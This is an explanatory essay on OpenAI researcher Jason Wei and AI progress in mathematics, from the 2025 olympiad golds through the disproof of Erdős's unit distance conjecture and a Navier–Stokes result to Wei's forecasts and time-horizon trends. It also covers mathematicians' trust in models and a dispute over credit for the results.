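A gold medal in 2025 is weaker evidence that a system can solve difficult problems than a gold in most years. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15 and the sixth 50. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad. In 2024 AlphaProof, Google's specialized system for formal proofs, had solved one rated 40. Five of the 2025 problems were therefore within reach of existing systems and the sixth was far beyond them, so the contest had no problem in the range where a new ability would have shown up.

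In the first problem, a given number of lines must cover a triangle of grid points, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. With four or more lines, one must run along a side. Removing it leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, so a solver can repeat the step until three lines are left. A person can see this from a sketch, but OpenAI's and Google's models both proved it with paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they lacked the spatial intuition.

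Epoch AI did find an advance in reliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already public, could solve the problem rated 25 when it had four tries, each the winner of a knockout among 32 candidate solutions. The experimental models had one submission per problem and made no mistakes on five of them. A system with a 50% chance of solving each of five problems would solve all five only about 3% of the time, and it would need about an 87% chance on each to solve all five half the time. Since Wei's idea was a way to train models on work that is hard to check, reliable proofs are better evidence for it than one very difficult solution would have been. But without the details of the method, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from his technique and how much from the extra computation.

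### From proofs to programs

A few weeks later OpenAI used the same model at the IOI. It did not train a special version this time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the company entered a group of general-purpose models, the best of which was the unmodified IMO model. OpenAI used another model and a simple rule to choose what to submit. Under the same time and submission limits as the students, the system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants and ahead of every other AI entrant. A year earlier, OpenAI had narrowly missed a bronze medal with the elaborate strategy Wei had helped to build.

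This supports the team's claim that its methods were not specific to mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the methods work on hard-to-verify tasks, because a judge can check a contest program automatically. Hsu and Wei hoped to see the benefits in everyday work, such as long reports that stay coherent and "I don't know" responses when a model can't answer a question. OpenAI did not include the new capabilities in GPT-5, which it released that August. Wei had warned that OpenAI would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

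The olympiad soon stopped being a useful measure of the best models. Ten months after the contest, Wei said on the OpenAI podcast that problems at that level already felt "far in the rearview mirror".

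## From contests to research mathematics, 2025 to 2026: the results and Wei's forecasts

On 20 May 2026, about a week before Wei made that remark, OpenAI (2026) reported a result well beyond olympiad level: an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which had stood for nearly 80 years.

Two of Wei's colleagues on the reasoning team, Lijie Chen and Hongxun Wu, gave the model the problem. Wei's known connection to the result is indirect. Chen said on the OpenAI podcast that the 2025 olympiad results had made him rethink his career as an assistant professor at Berkeley. He talked to Wei that October and then joined the company.

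### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives about $2n$, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A grid does better if the chosen distance is longer than its spacing. From any point well inside a grid, 12 other points lie exactly 5 steps away in a straight line: four along the axes, and eight reached by going 3 one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of five turns those distances into units and gives about $6n$ pairs. At a distance of $\sqrt{1105}$, about 33 steps, each point has 32 partners, which gives about $16n$. But longer distances need bigger grids, since points near the edge lose partners. Erdős showed that the best choice gives

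$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. As $n$ grows, the exponent sinks very slowly towards 1.

He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The best upper limit anyone has proved, from 1984, is much higher, around $n^{4/3}$.

OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for infinitely many values of $n$ and a fixed δ above zero. Its proof did not give a value for δ, but Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that 0.014 works. By a rough calculation, Sawin's bound exceeds the square grid's count only once the number of points has about $10^{21}$ digits. The conjecture is about what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so the model's result still refutes it.

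### Replacing the Gaussian integers

The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian integer factors, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance $\sqrt{65}$ from the origin, such as $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$ or $(2+i)(3-2i)=8-i$. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of points that share the same distance from the origin. But the primes get larger (17, 29, 37 and so on), and each one increases that distance, so the grid must be larger too.

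The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with the roots of some polynomial, and its degree is the number of independent components in each of its numbers. In a field of high degree, one small prime can split into many factors. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that needs only the prime 101, in fields where it splits into $f$ pairs of factors and $f$ can be arbitrarily large. Each pair offers a choice, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with $f$ while the prime stays at 101.

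Numbers in such a field have $f$ positions in the plane instead of one. The proof collects numbers whose positions all lie within a disc of fixed size, then plots one position for each. In the fields it uses, a number one unit from the origin in one position is one unit from the origin in all of them. Adding such a number to a point that isn't too near the edge therefore gives another point in the collection, exactly one unit away.

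Suppose the collection has $A^f$ points and each has on average $B^f$ partners, where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $f$. Then $n=A^f$, and the number of pairs is

$$\tfrac12 (AB)^f=\tfrac12\, n^{1+\log B/\log A}.$$

If $B$ is greater than 1, the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, however large $f$ becomes. With made-up values of 1,000 for $A$ and 1.1 for $B$, δ would be about 0.014.

Getting $B$ above 1 is the hard part. Most number fields lack unique factorization, so many of the choices do not correspond to a number, and the integers of complicated fields are spread more thinly. Both losses can outweigh the gain as the degree rises. Golod and Shafarevich had long ago built infinite towers of fields that control these losses, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout such a tower. The model applied these results to a problem in plane geometry.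 Its version was somewhat more complicated than the one with 101, using several primes and a different kind of tower.

Sawin explains in the companion paper why specialists had missed this. If you replace the Gaussian integers with any single richer field and let the number of points grow, you get Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that richer fields help. The advantage appears only if the field's degree grows too. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree, had thought of raising the degree but considered it "a very scary dynamic".

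### Waiting for the bug

Chen and Wu were testing two internal models on a selection of Erdős's problems, and both models produced correct solutions. Chen and Wu asked the question without using a procedure to steer the search. The models could browse the web and run code, and one of them began by looking up "unit" in the Cambridge Dictionary.

Chen and Wu had a model check the proof, then took it to two mathematicians at the company, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. Sawhney first said it was definitely wrong, but later put the chance that it was right at 50%. Wei also expected a mistake. On the podcast, he said researchers learn that results too good to be true usually come from a faulty experiment, so he decided to "wait for them to find the bug". After some days without one, he began to think this might be the one time in a hundred that such a result was real.

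OpenAI then asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Nine of them published the companion paper, whose version of the argument is only a few pages long. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line computer-checked version in Lean, which assumes two older theorems and proves the rest. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close to that standard.

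OpenAI later ran the model on the problem repeatedly with different amounts of test-time compute. At the highest setting, the model solved it in nearly half of its attempts, so the original proof was not a fluke. The publicly available GPT-5.5 has also solved it, with more guidance.

### Four forecasts

Wei has publicly stated his expectations several times. In the July 2025 thread announcing the olympiad gold, he recalled that Steinhardt, one of his Berkeley advisers, had asked him in 2021 to forecast progress in mathematics. Wei predicted that the best model would score 30% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. Google's Minerva passed 50% in 2022, and by July 2025 the best models solved nearly all the problems.

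In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Noam Brown asked him when a model would win IMO gold. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he had thought 2025 "really unlikely". He later hoped to reach it by April 2025, the only one of the four forecasts that was too early.

The same interview, recorded just after the olympiad, contains Wei's least accurate forecast so far. Asked whether models would be solving Millennium Prize problems within a year, Wei said they were "still very far away". (The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.) He also thought models were weaker at combinatorics because it often demands leaps of insight, whereas they did well on problems made of many small steps. Ten months later, OpenAI's model became known for a result in combinatorial geometry that used an idea from a distant field.

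Fourteen months after the interview, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. The proof shows that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid initially at rest. The official statement of the problem allows a solution of this form. OpenAI also published a Lean proof with the paper. Its announcement names none of its researchers, so it doesn't establish whether Wei took part in the work.

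Wei gave no date, so nobody can say exactly how wrong he was. He reasoned that people had spent lifetimes on these problems and made little headway on most of them. Navier–Stokes may have been an exception. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build singularities by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but they lacked a way to keep the outside force smooth.

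### Does the time horizon explain the record?

Wei based his pessimism about research on how long problems take people to solve. A grade-school problem takes someone good at mathematics a few seconds, and an IMO problem takes a brilliant student about an hour and a half. A research result takes the same student, as an adult, perhaps 1,500 hours. Mathematicians had spent tens or hundreds of thousands of hours on Millennium problems. Researchers use "time horizon" to mean the length of task a model can handle, measured in human working time.

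Going from 1.5 to 1,500 hours is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. By Wei's account, models had taken roughly two years to make a jump of about the same size, from five seconds to an hour and a half, doubling about every two and a half months. At that pace they would have reached 1,500 hours in the summer of 2027. The unit distance result came ten months after the olympiad, which would mean a doubling every month.

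The problem may not have required 1,500 hours of work. One of the three researchers on the OpenAI podcast said that models' time horizons were doubling every few months, but that some hard problems have "pretty short paths for the solution" for anyone good enough to find them. Inventing a new kind of mathematics takes years or decades, and the speaker expected models to do that later.

The companion paper offers some support for this. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that if a similar group of experts had looked for a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one in about the time that was spent studying the model's. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. According to Thomas Bloom, a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to doubt Erdős, have faith in number fields, and have a command of class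 field theory, the branch of number theory behind the towers.

Still, the estimate of how long the problem would take an expert would have to be much lower to fit the slower trend. If the horizon had doubled every three months since the olympiad, it would have grown about tenfold, to 15 hours. It is hard to believe that an expert could have solved this problem in only 15 hours, and Tsimerman warned against declaring a proof obvious after reading it.

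Gowers suggested a measure of difficulty that fits this case better than hours do. If the shortest binary string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof has $k$ bits, and the reconstruction then takes time $t$, the difficulty is something like $2^k+t$, because an expert without the hints could try every possible string. The hint "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, or somewhat more in this case because it was so unexpected. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed few hints, and fewer than the celebrated human proof of Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances. A model can try the unpromising branches of such a search, which people skip when they are short of time.

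One success is also weak evidence about a horizon, which describes how models do on typical tasks of a given length. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many other problems the model had tried or solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a Google DeepMind system, also in May 2026, solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, or 2.5%. Those problems vary widely in difficulty, but a model that could reliably do 1,500 hours of mathematical work should have solved more of them.

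The Navier–Stokes result is hard to fit to the argument for another reason. Going from an hour and a half to 100,000 hours in 14 months would take 16 doublings, one every 27 days. But about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked in parallel, and they had a solution some 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had run throughout, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, but the total is at least of the order Wei had in mind. He may have been roughly right about the amount of work and wrong to treat it as a single long task. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI's staff moved useful ideas between groups, so much of the work could be done in parallel.

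The record therefore fits fast growth, but not a steady doubling time that anyone could have used to predict when each result would come. Models solved the tasks in the order Wei gave, starting with grade-school problems, then the olympiad, then a research problem, then a Millennium problem. The gaps between these results were much shorter than his figures in hours implied.

### Trust, AI research and the mathematicians

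Wei advises researchers who want to use these models to learn how far they can trust them and what the models still can't do. He admitted on the podcast that he does this badly himself. He called himself "sort of a dinosaur" because he started at OpenAI before the current tools existed and still tends to treat models like those from six months earlier. Chen doubles his trust in the models every month and reduces it when something fails.

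That suits people who can tell when something has failed. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that many users cannot. They post papers of 100 to 200 pages that a model has written and checked but no human has read. Wood expected that models would often produce a convincing argument more easily than a correct proof. When Wei suspected the unit distance proof was wrong, the company had experts on hand who settled the matter in only a few days.

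The next milestone he looks forward to is AI that can do AI research. He said the field has many unsolved problems and that the limits of researchers' own intelligence hold it back. He is optimistic about making AI widely available because the world wants more intelligence than people can supply. Reaching that milestone would also upset any forecast that assumes a constant doubling time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an essay from March 2026, already saw a possible upward bend in the best-known time-horizon chart, published by the evaluation group METR, and attributed it to the use of AI in developing AI.

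When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it too predicted a serious role for AI in AI research, and said this made it more urgent to understand how to align very intelligent systems. That statement was the company's, and neither interviewer asked Wei about risk, so it is unclear from the interviews whether he still holds the view in the 2023 jailbreak study that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the models they protect.

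One of the three researchers on the podcast said OpenAI should give mathematicians the tools and let them direct the computing power at questions they consider important, rather than arrive from outside, solve a lot of a field's problems and leave behind "AI slop". The speaker also said that working through Erdős's list was not meant to be a race.

By September it looked like one. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had actually solved a related problem about fluids without friction. They published in a hurry after word leaked, and Buckmaster apologized that one of their papers could "only be described as AI slop". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also asked whether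 private material from their use of OpenAI's coding tool had played a role. OpenAI said it had not looked at their data, but could not rule out that anonymized data from their use had helped improve its models. Even if Buckmaster's suspicion is unfounded, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a problem because it heard that someone else was close, rather than letting researchers choose where the computing power went.

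Noga Alon, one of the nine mathematicians behind the companion paper, has solved dozens of Erdős problems but has now stopped trying, because he sees no point when AI can do it. Bloom and three colleagues, by contrast, gained from the unit distance result. Within days, they used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

On 26 October OpenAI tried a different way of releasing results. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents three new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics, and calls OpenAI's manuscripts "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organize groups to make sense of each result and advise on how to publish it. This is closer to what the podcast described, although the experts still came in after the models had finished.
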